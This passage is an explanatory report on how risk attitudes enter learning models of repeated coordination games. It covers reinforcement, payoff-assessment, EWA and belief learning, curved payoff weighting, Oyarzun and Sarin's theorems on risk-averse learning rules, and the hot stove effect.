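# Risk Attitudes in Learning from Experience: How Curved Payoff Weighting Shapes Play in Repeated Games

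## How players learn from past payoffs, and where attitude to risk enters

Learning in games is the branch of game theory that studies how people change their choices as they play the same game repeatedly. A game is any situation in which each person's earnings depend on others' choices as well as their own. Classical game theory studies how fully informed, perfectly rational players would act, while learning theory starts from a simpler player, who notices which choices have paid well and makes them more often. Psychologists call this tendency the law of effect, and evidence for it in people and animals goes back at least to Thorndike's work of 1898.

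A model of a player who learns from past payoffs needs a measure of how well each choice has paid. The obvious measure is the money earned, but a learner may weigh money on a curve, so that a large payoff counts for proportionally more or less than a small one. When two players have to coordinate and the better outcome is also the riskier one to aim for, the shape of that curve can determine which outcome they reach, how soon, and whether they coordinate at all.

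### Safe and Risky

Two players, Ann and Bob, each choose between two actions, Safe and Risky, without seeing the other's choice. Safe pays 4 whatever the other player does. Risky pays 9 if both choose it and 1 otherwise. In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob plays Risky | Bob plays Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays Risky | 9, 9 | 1, 4 |
| Ann plays Safe | 4, 1 | 4, 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by switching alone. This game has two in which nobody randomizes. If both play Risky, a player who switches to Safe drops from 9 to 4. If both play Safe, a player who switches to Risky drops from 4 to 1. Each player wants to match the other, so this is a coordination game. The equilibrium concept alone doesn't predict which choice they will match on.

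Theorists have several criteria for choosing between such equilibria, which Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) state in terms of four payoffs in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*. The payoff to Risky is $a$ when the opponent also plays Risky and $b$ when the opponent plays Safe. The payoffs to Safe in the same two cases are $c$ and $d$. Here $a=9$, $b=1$ and $c=d=4$.

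The payoff-dominant outcome is the coordinated outcome that pays every player more. Here it is both players choosing Risky, since $a>d$. The risk-dominant action is the one with the higher expected payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent, Risky pays 5 on average and Safe pays 4, so Risky is also risk-dominant. An equivalent test is $a-c>d-b$, which holds here because $5>3$. The maximin action is the one with the highest worst-case payoff. This is Safe, whose worst payoff is 4, compared with 1 for Risky.

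There is also a dividing line in what a player expects of the opponent. Ann does better with Risky if the probability that Bob plays Risky exceeds the best-response threshold

$$\frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)} = \frac{3}{5+3} = \frac{3}{8}.$$

In a third equilibrium, both players randomize and choose Risky with this probability. It is unstable, because a slight shift in either direction gives both players a reason to move further that way. In this game, a concave payoff curve raises the threshold and a convex one lowers it.

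So the pull towards Safe comes only from its guaranteed payoff. In many well-studied games, payoff dominance and risk dominance favor different equilibria, and *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) deals only with games of this kind. Raising the payoff to Safe from 4 to 6 would turn this game into one of them. Both playing Risky would still be the better outcome, at 9 each, but against an opponent who flips a coin, Risky would average 5 and Safe would earn 6.

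A repeated game is the same game played over several rounds. Much of the theory of repeated games concerns players who plan ahead and use later rounds to reward or punish each other. The learners discussed here instead look back at their past payoffs and choose for the current round alone. Experimenters can encourage this by changing subjects' opponents between rounds. In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) set out to explain data from subjects who played ten rounds, each against a different opponent, which kept every round close to a one-shot game.

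### Three learning rules, and belief learning for contrast

Learning models of this type give each action a running score and turn the scores into a choice. Roth and Erev call the score a propensity and others call it an assessment; this report uses the term attraction. $A_k(t)$ is the attraction of action $k$ after round $t$, and $x$ is the payoff the player received in that round.

The reinforcement rule of Roth and Erev adds the payoff to the attraction of the action just played and leaves the others alone:

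$$A_k(t) = A_k(t-1) + x.$$

The player then chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to the attractions: $p_k = A_k / \sum_j A_j$. Because the attractions only grow, a payoff of a given size changes the probabilities less and less. This reproduces another old finding in psychology, that learning curves start steep and then flatten. The sum of the starting attractions determines how fast the player learns at first. Roth and Erev set it at 10, about the size of a typical payoff in their games. With a much larger sum, the first few rounds would barely change the probabilities.

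A player needs to know only their own choices and payoffs to apply the rule. Roth and Erev insisted on this because they did not want a model of the subject to rely on facts the subject could not observe. In an ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. A proposer whose offer is rejected never finds out which other offers would have been accepted.

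Sarin and Vahid (1999), in *Payoff Assessments without Probabilities*, proposed a rule that needs equally little information but treats bad payoffs quite differently. The payoff-assessment rule, which the same two economists restate in *Predicting How People Play Games* (1999), replaces the running total with a moving average:

$$A_k(t) = (1-\alpha)\,A_k(t-1) + \alpha x,$$

again only for the action just played. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The player picks the action with the highest attraction, with no randomness. An attraction is now an estimate of what the action will pay, so a disappointing payoff lowers it, and recent payoffs keep their influence however long play goes on. The player need not know the payoff table or even that there is an opponent.

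Experience-weighted attraction, or EWA, comes from Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*. It brings in the forgone payoff, meaning what an action not chosen would have paid given what the others did. Let $\pi_k(t)$ be what action $k$ paid or would have paid in round $t$. The rule keeps a measure of accumulated experience, $N(t)$, alongside the attractions:

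$$N(t) = \rho N(t-1) + 1, \qquad A_k(t) = \frac{\phi N(t-1) A_k(t-1) + w_k(t)\,\pi_k(t)}{N(t)}.$$

The weight $w_k(t)$ is 1 for the action played and $\delta$ for every other action. The parameters $\phi$ and $\rho$ set how quickly old attractions and experience fade. With $\delta=0$ and $\rho=0$ the rule is a form of reinforcement learning. Camerer and Ho estimated $\delta$ to be around one half in three sets of experiments.

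EWA models usually turn attractions into choices by the logit formula,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\lambda A_k}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda A_j}},$$

in which $\lambda$ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in attraction. At $\lambda=0$ the player picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the player almost always takes the action with the highest attraction. Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, gives the standard interpretation: the player adds a random shock to each attraction and then takes the highest. Only the gap between attractions matters here, whereas in Roth and Erev's proportional formula it is their ratio.

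Learning from past payoffs differs from learning by forming beliefs about the opponent. In fictitious play, the classic version of belief learning, Ann counts how often Bob has chosen each action, treats the frequencies as probabilities, works out the expected payoff of each of her own actions and picks the better action. She has to know the payoff table and see what Bob did. Both fictitious play and payoff assessment simplify the world. Sarin and Vahid point out that a fictitious player treats the opponent's behavior as stationary, while their payoff-assessment learner treats each action as though it had a single payoff to discover.

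EWA contains both families, although they look very different. Camerer and Ho found that with $\delta=1$ and $\phi=\rho$ the attractions are exactly the expected payoffs a belief learner would compute, and a single round of the game is enough to show this.

### One disappointing round

Ann starts with an attraction of 5 for Risky and 4 for Safe, the payoffs she would expect if she thought Bob equally likely to choose either action. Suppose she plays Risky and Bob plays Safe, so she earns 1. The table shows her attractions after this round, with payoffs in plain money, $N(0)=1$, and $\lambda=1$ in the logit formula.

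| Rule | Risky | Safe | Ann's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 6 | 4 | Risky with probability 60% (before: 56%) |
| Payoff assessment, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ | 3 | 4 | Safe (before: Risky) |
| EWA, $\delta=\tfrac12$, $\phi=1$, $\rho=0$ | 6 | 6 | Risky with probability 50% (before: 73%) |
| Belief learning, $\delta=\phi=\rho=1$ | 3 | 4 | Risky with probability 27% (before: 73%) |

Reinforcement makes Ann more likely to repeat the choice that disappointed her, since any positive payoff adds to that choice's total. The EWA row depends almost entirely on $\delta$. Her probability of playing Risky would have risen to 88% if she had ignored what Safe would have paid ($\delta=0$), and fallen to 12% if she had counted it in full ($\delta=1$).

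Direct counting gives the same result as the last row. Ann began as if she had seen Bob play once, half Risky and half Safe. She then saw him play Safe, so she now believes he will play Risky with probability one quarter, and her expected payoff from Risky is $\tfrac14\cdot 9+\tfrac34\cdot 1=3$.

Payoff assessment gives the same two numbers here, but the two rules give different values after another round. Suppose Ann now plays Safe while Bob tries Risky. If Ann is a belief learner, she sees Bob's choice, puts the probability of Risky back at one half, and values it at 5 again. If she is a payoff assessor, she learns nothing new about Risky because she did not play it. Her attraction for it stays at 3, Safe still pays 4, and she never tries Risky again. *An Adaptive Learning Model in Coordination Games* (2013) proves more generally that a player abandons an action for good once its attraction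 falls below the worst payoff of some other action. The paper also identifies a favorable counterpart. If Ann and Bob ever both play Risky, each receives the best payoff Risky can give, their attractions for it rise, and they keep playing it.

These calculations use unadjusted money payoffs, and that assumption can affect the predictions. Adding a constant $C$ to every payoff in the game changes no player's incentives. Under EWA, however, the action Ann played gains $C$ and the other gains only $\delta C$, so with $\rho=0$ the gap between their attractions moves by $(1-\delta)C$ in every round. If 10 is added to each payoff, Ann's disappointing 1 becomes 11, and under reinforcement her probability of playing Risky next time is 80% instead of 60%. A belief learner's choices do not change. According to Xie, treating money as the learner's utility assumes that zero dollars is the border between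 success and failure. Xie includes payoff assessment among the affected rules, though for that rule the effect disappears if the starting attractions shift by the same constant.

### Three places for a curve

A payoff transformation is an increasing function $u$ that a model applies to money payoffs before the learner uses them. The usual example for positive payoffs is the power function $u(x)=x^r$, which leaves payoffs unchanged when $r=1$. When $r<1$ the curve is concave, so each extra unit counts for less than the last and the learner is risk averse. When $r>1$ the curve is convex, so each extra unit counts for more and the learner is risk loving. For example, the payoffs 1, 4 and 9 become 1, 2 and 3 at $r=\tfrac12$, and 1, 16 and 81 at $r=2$.

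Since $u$ is increasing, it preserves the order of certain payoffs. Ann and Bob therefore have the same two pure equilibria for every $r$, and only their evaluation of uncertain prospects changes. In *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, Weinstein studies this kind of change in players who reason about one another. A model of learning must also specify at what point in the process the curve applies.

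The curve may apply to each payoff as the learner receives and stores it, so that $u(x)$ replaces $x$ in the update formula, as in Xie's general learning model. Suppose Ann, with her starting attractions of 5 and 4, plays Risky and Bob does too. Under reinforcement with plain money, she repeats Risky with probability $14/18$, or 78%. The probability is 96% with $r=2$ and 67% with $r=\tfrac12$. If she plays Safe first instead, her probability of repeating it is 62% with plain money, 80% with $r=2$ and 55% with $r=\tfrac12$. The convex curve strengthens whichever action she plays first, because squaring makes every payoff above 1 larger as well as widening the gap between 4 and 9. A power function thus changes the speed of learning along with the attitude to risk, and the two are easy to confuse.

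The curve may instead apply to the payoffs an action could yield, each weighted by the probability the player gives it. This is how risk attitude enters for a belief learner. Against a Bob who is equally likely to do either, Risky is worth $(3+1)/2=2$ to a player with $r=\tfrac12$, exactly the same as Safe, while to a player with $r=2$ it is worth 41 against 16. Mohammadi and colleagues use a related formula, the entropic risk measure, which values a random payoff $R$ at

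$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right].$$

For $\beta$ close to zero, this is roughly the average payoff plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so spread raises the value when $\beta$ is positive and lowers it when $\beta$ is negative. Against the same coin-flipping Bob, Risky is worth 5 at $\beta=0$, about 8.3 at $\beta=1$ and about 1.7 at $\beta=-1$, while Safe is worth 4 for every $\beta$. The formula gives the result in units of money, which avoids the inflation that squaring caused.

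The difference between applying the curve to stored payoffs and applying it to possible ones is largest when players have little experience. If Ann is a belief learner, she can be drawn to a 9 she has never earned, because she knows it is in the payoff table. If she learns only from her own past payoffs, a convex curve cannot enlarge the 9 until she and Bob have both played Risky in the same round.

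Finally, a learner may measure payoffs as gains and losses from a reference point. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, study a model in which the reinforcement is $x-R(t)$, where the reference point $R(t)$ is a weighted average of past payoffs. In their simulations, it starts at zero and moves 1% of the way toward a payoff above it, but 2% of the way toward a payoff below it. Once Ann's reference point is 4, playing Safe adds nothing to Safe's attraction, while a payoff of 9 from Risky adds 5 to Risky's attraction and a payoff of 1 subtracts 3. If we ignore the model's terms for forgetting and experimentation, her disappointing first round would then cut the probability of Risky from 56% to 33%, whereas plain reinforcement raised it.

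A model with a reference point can also treat gains and losses differently. Xie describes a model by Chmura and coauthors in which the reference point is the most a player can guarantee, here 4, and losses below it count twice as much as gains above it. They implement this by halving the gains, so 9 becomes 6.5 while 4 and 1 stay the same. Against a coin-flipping opponent, Risky is then worth 3.75, slightly less than Safe. With a fixed reference point, this is another concave curve, with a kink at 4. This no longer holds if the reference point drifts, because the same 4 dollars can be a gain in one round and a loss in a later one.

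### Why expected-utility theory does not settle the matter

Learning models need their own account of attitudes to risk because the standard one, expected-utility theory, requires probabilities. In that theory, a person assigns a utility $u(x)$ to each amount of money $x$, multiplies it by the probability of getting that amount, adds up the products and chooses the action with the highest sum. Risk aversion is the concavity of $u$. The learners of Roth and Erev or Sarin and Vahid have no probabilities, only one number for each action. *Learning and Risk Aversion* (Oyarzun and Sarin, 2011) starts from the observation that expected-utility theory cannot explain why people make cautious choices when they neither know the probabilities nor hold beliefs about them.

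The traditional answer is that people who lack objective probabilities act on subjective ones. *Decision Making and Trade without Probabilities* notes that this approach requires the agent to already have a list of the possible states of the world to assign probabilities to. That is reasonable if Ann has read the payoff table, and the theory then works well, because belief learning with curved payoff weighting is expected utility applied afresh each round. It is much less reasonable if Ann presses one of two buttons, sees a number, and has never heard of Bob.

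One also cannot infer the curve from such a learner's choices. If Bob plays Risky nine times in ten, independently each round, Risky averages 8.2 against Safe's 4, and even an expected-utility maximizer with $r=\tfrac12$ would choose it, at 2.8 against 2. But suppose Ann uses payoff assessment with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and no curve. Her attraction for Risky climbs towards 9, but two Safes in a row from Bob are enough to take it below 5 and then below 3. Sooner or later that happens, and she settles on Safe for good. Vostroknutov (2007) proves the general version in *Non-Probabilistic Decision Making with Memory Constraints*. A learner of this type who remembers only recent payoffs ends up with the maximin action. If her average instead takes in the whole past, with no single payoff keeping a lasting share of the weight, and she sometimes chooses by mistake, she ends up with the action that has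 the highest expected payoff. The difference in memory makes the first learner look extremely risk averse and the second look risk neutral.

Oyarzun and Sarin respond by defining risk attitude as a property of the learning rule. They measure payoffs in money and call an action safest if every risk-averse expected-utility maximizer would choose it over the others. A learning rule is risk averse if the learner's probability of choosing one of the safest actions never falls on average from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions. The definition doesn't require the learner to have a utility function or beliefs. The condition is demanding, and some familiar learning rules are neither risk averse nor risk seeking.

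## Theorems about a single learner: which learning rules favor safe or risky choices

Oyarzun and Sarin define a risk-averse learning rule, then prove which rules fit the definition and where those rules lead in the long run. Their results concern one person who faces fixed payoff distributions. In the running example, Ann is the learner, and Bob chooses Risky with the same probability in every round, whatever has happened before. If Bob were learning too, Ann's payoff distributions would change over time, and the theorems would not apply.

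### The shape of a risk-averse rule

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 0 or 8 with equal chance. Both average 4, so the sure action is the safest one. Let $\sigma_a$ be the probability that the learner plays action $a$ now, and let $L_{b,x}(a)$ be the probability of $a$ in the next round if the learner now plays $b$ and receives $x$. The expected change in the probability of $a$ is

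$$f(a)=\sum_b \sigma_b\,\mathbb{E}_b\!\left[L_{b,x}(a)\right]-\sigma_a,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_b$ averages over the payoffs of action $b$. In these terms, a rule is risk averse in Oyarzun and Sarin's sense, or monotonically risk averse, if $f$ added up over the safest actions is never negative, whatever the payoff distributions.

Oyarzun and Sarin prove that a rule has this property exactly when it meets two conditions. The rule must be impartial, meaning that no action's probability changes on average when all actions have the same payoff distribution. The new probability of each unplayed action must also be a convex function of the payoff received.

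The proof that these conditions are enough is short. For a safest action $a$, impartiality turns the expected change into

$$f(a)=\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma_b\Big(\mathbb{E}_b\!\left[L_{b,x}(a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_a\!\left[L_{b,x}(a)\right]\Big).$$

Each bracket is the average of a convex function over the payoffs of $b$ minus its average over the payoffs of $a$. The two sets of payoffs have the same mean, but those of $b$ are more spread out, and spreading payoffs around the same mean never lowers the average of a convex function. So no bracket is negative.

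Since probabilities sum to one, convexity for the unplayed actions makes the probability of the played action concave in its payoff. A payoff 4 below the mean then lowers the action's probability by more than a payoff 4 above the mean raises it. A risk-averse person's utility curve has the same shape, but this curve describes how choices change. Concavity for the played action alone is a weaker property, and a rule that has it but isn't monotonically risk averse will not, in general, lead to the safest action, however long the learner plays.

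If the convex functions are replaced with concave ones, the rule is monotonically risk seeking, and if they are replaced with straight lines, it is risk neutral. In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) studied people with little prior information and little feedback, and looked for rules under which some aspect of performance improves on average from each round to the next. They also considered unbiased rules, which move no probability on average when all actions have the same mean payoff. Oyarzun and Sarin show that the unbiased rules are exactly the monotonically risk-neutral ones, so a learner who uses one responds only to the mean of a payoff distribution.

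In *Mean and variance responsive learning* (2012), Oyarzun and Sarin find that learning rules that respond to variance as well as the mean involve quadratic transformations of payoffs. This makes sense because the variance is the average squared payoff minus the square of the average payoff, and a learner who sees one payoff at a time can track the average squared payoff only by squaring each one.

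### Cross's rule with a curved payoff

The economist John Cross proposed a rule in 1973 that makes the theorem easy to see at work. The learner stores nothing except the choice probabilities. After playing $a$ and receiving $x$, the learner updates them to

$$\sigma_a \leftarrow \sigma_a+(1-\sigma_a)\,u(x),\qquad \sigma_b \leftarrow \sigma_b-\sigma_b\,u(x)\ \text{ for every other } b.$$

Here $u$ is a payoff transformation with values between 0 and 1. Cross's own rule uses $u(x)=x$, with payoffs already between 0 and 1. When an action earns payoff $x$, the probability of playing it moves a fraction $u(x)$ of the way from its current value to 1.

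Action $a$ gains $(1-\sigma_a)u(x)$ when the learner plays it and loses $\sigma_a u(x)$ when the learner plays something else. If $U_a$ is the mean of $u(x)$ for action $a$, the expected change is

$$f(a)=\sigma_a\Big[(1-\sigma_a)U_a-\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma_b U_b\Big]=\sigma_a\big(U_a-\bar U\big),$$

where $\bar U=\sum_b\sigma_bU_b$ is the average over all actions at their current probabilities. This is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average.

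In this example, a learner chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble on 0 or 8, with $u(x)=(x/8)^r$, and is equally likely to choose either at the start. The table gives the probability of choosing the sure action after one round.

| What happens | Chance | $r=\tfrac12$ | $r=1$ | $r=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner takes the sure 4 | 1/2 | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| Learner gambles and wins 8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
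| Learner gambles and gets 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.552 | 0.500 | 0.4375 |

The sure action's probability therefore changes on average by about $+0.052$ for the concave curve, 0 for plain money and $-0.0625$ for the convex curve. The formula gives the same numbers. For $r=\tfrac12$, the sure action has $U=0.707$ and the gamble has $U=0.5$, so the change is $0.5\times(0.707-0.604)$. Because the scaling fixes 0 and 8, the curve changes only the value of the 4, which counts for more than half of the best payoff under a concave curve and less than half under a convex one.

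### From one round to the long run

The table also shows that a learner who gambles first and wins 8 gives the sure action a probability of 0 and never plays it. Even with $r=\tfrac12$, where the average drift favors the sure action, this happens to a quarter of learners after a single round.

Oyarzun and Sarin's long-run theorem uses two further conditions to deal with such problems. The first, which they call the non-shrinking condition, is that the rule's response to differences in risk, relative to the current probabilities, must stay above some minimum for as long as the learner still plays both safe and risky actions. The second is slow learning, where a slow version of a rule moves the probabilities only a fraction $\theta$ of the way that the original rule would. By the theorem, a monotonically risk-averse rule that satisfies the non-shrinking condition has slow versions that lead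 to the safest actions with probability as close to 1 as one likes. The learner must begin with some chance of playing a safest action, because an impartial rule never raises an action's probability from zero.

Slow learning works because luck averages out over many small steps, so the probabilities stay close to their expected path, which leads to the safest action. In the example with $r=\tfrac12$, Oyarzun and Sarin's method gives a lower bound of 58% on the probability that a learner at full speed ends up with the sure action. The risk of an early lock-in keeps this probability below 75%. The lower bound rises to 96% with $\theta=0.1$ and to 99.8% with $\theta=0.05$.

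Slow learning takes many rounds. At $\theta=0.05$, the expected path takes about 210 rounds to raise the sure action's probability from 50% to 90%, far more than the ten rounds that Roth and Erev's subjects played. Oyarzun and Sarin leave open whether slow learning is necessary, though earlier work on learning machines found limits below 1 for faster learners.

The same method gives a more general result about payoff transformations. For any continuous utility function $u$, there is a learning rule whose slow versions lead, with probability close to 1, to the choice that an expected-utility maximizer with that $u$ would make if they knew the payoff distributions. Cross's rule with the curve $u$ is one such rule. A person who has never formed a belief about the gamble can thus come to choose like someone who knows the odds and dislikes risk.

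This result depends on the learner's probabilities responding linearly to $u(x)$. Many popular rules respond nonlinearly to payoffs, so $u$ determines only part of the learner's attitude to risk.

### The reinforcement rule avoids risk even with plain money

The basic reinforcement rule is the main example. Let $q$ be the attraction of an action the learner did not play, and $Q$ the total of all attractions. After a payoff $x$ from some other action, the unplayed action has probability

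$$\frac{q}{Q+x}.$$

This falls as $x$ rises, but at a decreasing rate, so it is convex. The rule is also impartial, so by Oyarzun and Sarin's theorem it is monotonically risk averse without any payoff transformation.

The learner tends to shift toward the sure action because each additional unit of payoff raises the probability of the played action by less than the previous unit did. Suppose the sure action and the gamble each start with an attraction of 5. A payoff of 4 raises the probability of the played action from 50% to $9/14$, or 64%. A payoff of 8 raises it only to $13/18$, or 72%, because the second 4 is added to a total the first 4 has already enlarged. At these attractions, the expected probability of the sure action rises by 0.016 in one round.

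A convex payoff transformation works against this effect. With $u(x)$ in place of $x$, the second derivative of the unplayed action's probability is

$$\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\,\frac{q}{Q+u}=\frac{q}{(Q+u)^3}\Big[2u'^2-u''(Q+u)\Big].$$

The rule becomes risk seeking when this is negative, that is, when

$$2u'^2<u''(Q+u).$$

A concave $u$ never satisfies the condition, because its $u''$ is zero or negative. A convex $u$ satisfies it more easily when $Q$ is large, because the right side grows with $Q$ and the left side does not depend on it. Once $Q$ is much larger than any single payoff, $q/(Q+u)$ is almost linear in $u$, so the dilution is negligible and only the curvature of $u$ matters.

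For the power function $u(x)=x^r$ with $r>1$, the condition simplifies to $x^r<Q(r-1)/(r+1)$. With squared payoffs, this means $x^2<Q/3$, so the rule is risk seeking for every gamble with payoffs up to 8 only if $Q$ exceeds 192. For a particular gamble, the rule's preference can reverse at a smaller $Q$. This table gives the expected change in the sure action's probability at equal odds.

| Total attraction $Q$ | Plain money | Squared payoffs |
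|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.016 | +0.046 |
| 32 | +0.003 | 0 |
| 100 | +0.0004 | −0.014 |

At $Q=10$, the learner avoids the gamble more strongly with squared payoffs than with plain money payoffs, because larger payoffs are diluted more. Above $Q=32$, the learner favors the gamble instead. A learner who starts at 10 and takes the sure action twice adds 16 each time and reaches 42, so it favors safety in the first round and risk by the third.

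The unit of payment matters for the same reason. Dividing payoffs by 8 before squaring them, while $Q$ stays at 10, has the same effect as raising $Q$ to 640. An economist who estimates a convex curve in a reinforcement model therefore needs to know the size of the attractions as well as the exponent to infer the subject's attitude to risk.

With plain money, the built-in risk aversion fades as $Q$ grows, and the rule may fail the non-shrinking condition for this reason. Oyarzun and Sarin's long-run theorem then gives no guarantee that the learner ends up with the safest action. They also study a modified rule that rescales the attractions after every round, so that their total stays at a constant $S$. A slow version of this rule leads, with high probability, to the choice of an expected-utility maximizer with

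$$u(x)=-\frac{1}{S+x}.$$

With $S=10$, such a person would value the gamble on 0 or 8 at 2.86, below its mean of 4. With $S=100$, they would value it at 3.85.

The effect is large enough to change Ann's choice. To maximize her expected money, she should play Risky whenever Bob plays it with probability above 0.375, but under the rescaled rule with $S=10$ the threshold is 0.51. If Bob flips a coin, Risky pays 5 on average and Safe pays 4, yet Ann will very probably settle on Safe if she learns slowly enough, even though no one built a payoff curve into her learning rule.

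### Simulations by March and Burgos

Before these theorems, computer simulations had shown the same tendency. In 1996, the organization theorist James March published simulations of three families of learning models from psychology. His simulated learners tended to prefer the sure option when the payoffs were gains and the gamble when they were losses, a pattern also seen in experiments on human choice.

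Burgos (2002), in *Learning to deal with risk*, simulated learners of the Roth–Erev type and of a type proposed by Börgers and Sarin. The learners chose repeatedly between two options, one a mean-preserving spread of the other (the same mean but more dispersion). On average, both types learned to make risk-averse choices, and this tendency was stronger for gains than for losses. Risk-averse choices were much more likely when one option was certain.

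Oyarzun and Sarin's theorem generalizes part of this evidence. One of March's models, fractional adjustment over gains, multiplies the probability of the unplayed action by $(1-\alpha)^x$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The rule is impartial, and the factor is convex in $x$. In the long run, slow versions of the model lead to the choices of a person with constant absolute risk aversion, whose caution towards a given gamble does not depend on wealth. The coefficient of risk aversion is $\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$. A person with $\alpha=0.1$ would value the gamble on 0 or 8 at 3.18, and a person with $\alpha=0.5$ would value it at 0.99. So $\alpha$ determines the learner's attitude to risk as well as how strongly the learner reacts to a payoff.

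Other models in the simulations fall outside the theorem because they are not impartial. These include March's version of fractional adjustment for losses, and models in which an attraction is an average of past payoffs and choice probabilities are proportional to the attractions. Suppose both of Ann's actions paid 4, but she had an attraction of 3 for Risky and 6 for Safe. With a moving average that gives half the weight to the latest payoff, playing Risky would raise its attraction to 3.5, and playing Safe would lower Safe's attraction to 5. Either way, Risky would become more probable, although the two actions pay the same. A concave payoff transformation doesn't remove this effect.

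Oyarzun and Sarin conclude that a simulation with a few gambles can mislead when a rule is neither monotonically risk averse nor risk seeking, because the pattern always fails for some other gambles. This is a fair warning about generalizing from March's and Burgos's results, but the theorem doesn't explain why averaging rules seem to produce cautious choices very often.

### Avoiding what has disappointed

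The explanation lies in which payoffs the learner sees. A learner who avoids an option after a bad experience stops receiving the information that could correct the impression, while a learner with an overly good impression tries the option again and finds out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. They offered it as an explanation for why people and organizations often look averse to risk and to change, which researchers usually attribute to character.

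In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking*, Denrell (2007) developed this into a formal theory. Suppose a learner with no payoff curve uses payoff assessment with weight $\alpha$ on the newest payoff and chooses by the logit formula with sensitivity $\lambda$. One option always pays $c$, and the other pays a normally distributed amount with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$.

The learner's estimate of the gamble changes only in rounds when the learner plays it. Counting only those rounds, the estimate settles into a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\alpha s^2/(2-\alpha)$, so it is right on average. But when the estimate stands at $A$, the learner waits an average of $1+e^{-\lambda(A-c)}$ rounds before playing the gamble again. Low estimates therefore last much longer than high ones. Averaging this waiting time over the normal distribution gives the long-run share of rounds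 in which the learner gambles:

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\lambda(\mu-c)+\dfrac{\alpha\lambda^2s^2}{2(2-\alpha)}\right)}.$$

The share exceeds one half only if

$$\mu-c>\frac{\alpha\lambda}{2(2-\alpha)}\,s^2.$$

The learner behaves as if it subtracts a penalty for variance from the mean payoff. The penalty grows when the learner gives more weight to recent payoffs or reacts more sharply to differences in attraction.

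Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, consider a gamble that is clearly better than a sure payoff of 1, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Under Denrell's condition, learners still come to prefer the sure option when $\alpha(\lambda+1)>2$. With $\lambda=7$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the long-run share of gambling from 90% to about 1%.

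In their simulations, learners who sometimes copied others' choices escaped this trap over a wider range of parameters, even though no one could see anyone else's earnings. Part of the benefit arose because copying led learners who had given up on the gamble to try it again, as one would expect if missing information causes the problem.

Denrell's result holds even under optimal learning: a risk-neutral person who follows an optimal learning policy may come to prefer a sure payoff to a gamble with the same mean and a symmetric distribution. After a run of bad payoffs, trying the gamble again means accepting a lower expected payoff now, so at some point it makes sense to stop. Some people who stop were just unlucky, but they don't find out because they no longer try the gamble.

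The shape of the gamble can reverse the effect. Consider a gamble that pays 5 nine times in ten and loses 5 otherwise, for a mean of 4. A learner who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing only 5s, and will then prefer it to a sure 4 until a loss arrives. Denrell finds that learners can become risk-seeking with gambles like this, which have a long tail on the bad side. He also finds that information about forgone payoffs increases risk taking, which helps separate two explanations of caution. If Ann avoids Risky because she weighs payoffs on a concave curve, she should keep avoiding it when she can see what it would have paid. If she avoids it because of a few unlucky rounds, seeing the forgone payoffs should lead her to choose it again.

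In a later paper, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the theory to learners who take a smaller sample of an option they think inferior instead of avoiding it completely.

A learner that remembers all its past payoffs can also come to favor safe actions. In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) study the standard $\varepsilon$-Greedy algorithm, which companies use for tasks such as recommending products. In each round, it picks an action at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the action with the highest average over all past payoffs. They consider the case where one action has a certain payoff and the others have the same mean with symmetric, continuous distributions. They prove that the probability of choosing the certain action tends to 1 if $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero slowly enough that random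 choices never stop.

Their proof tracks the running total of the gamble's payoffs relative to the sure payoff. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.02$ and there are two actions. The algorithm plays the gamble in 99% of rounds while the total is positive, so the total changes quickly, but in only 1% of rounds while it is negative, so each change takes about a hundred rounds. Each change is equally likely to be up or down, but the total is below zero nearly all the time because it changes so slowly there.

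The previous section described Vostroknutov's result that a learner who averages the whole past and sometimes errs ends up choosing the action with the highest expected payoff. Haupt and Narayanan's theorem covers the case where expected payoffs tie. They also report that the preference for the safer action can persist for a while when the riskier one has a strictly higher mean. In simulations, risk aversion went from complete to partial when the safer action's payoffs varied slightly or the riskier action's payoff distribution was asymmetric.

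They give two ways to remove the bias. One gives more weight to payoffs from actions that the algorithm was unlikely to choose at the time. The other adds a bonus to the estimate of any action with few observations, so that the algorithm keeps returning to neglected actions. With either correction, the algorithm chooses actions with the same mean payoff equally often, under conditions on the amount of exploration and the size of the bonus. Both corrections change how the algorithm handles missing data and leave the payoffs unchanged.

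### Aspirations that adjust to experience

In all of these results, learning leads away from risk neutrality, but it can also lead towards it. *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) studies a person who has a target and always picks the lottery most likely to reach it. The target is the average of everything the person has received so far, including an arbitrary starting value.

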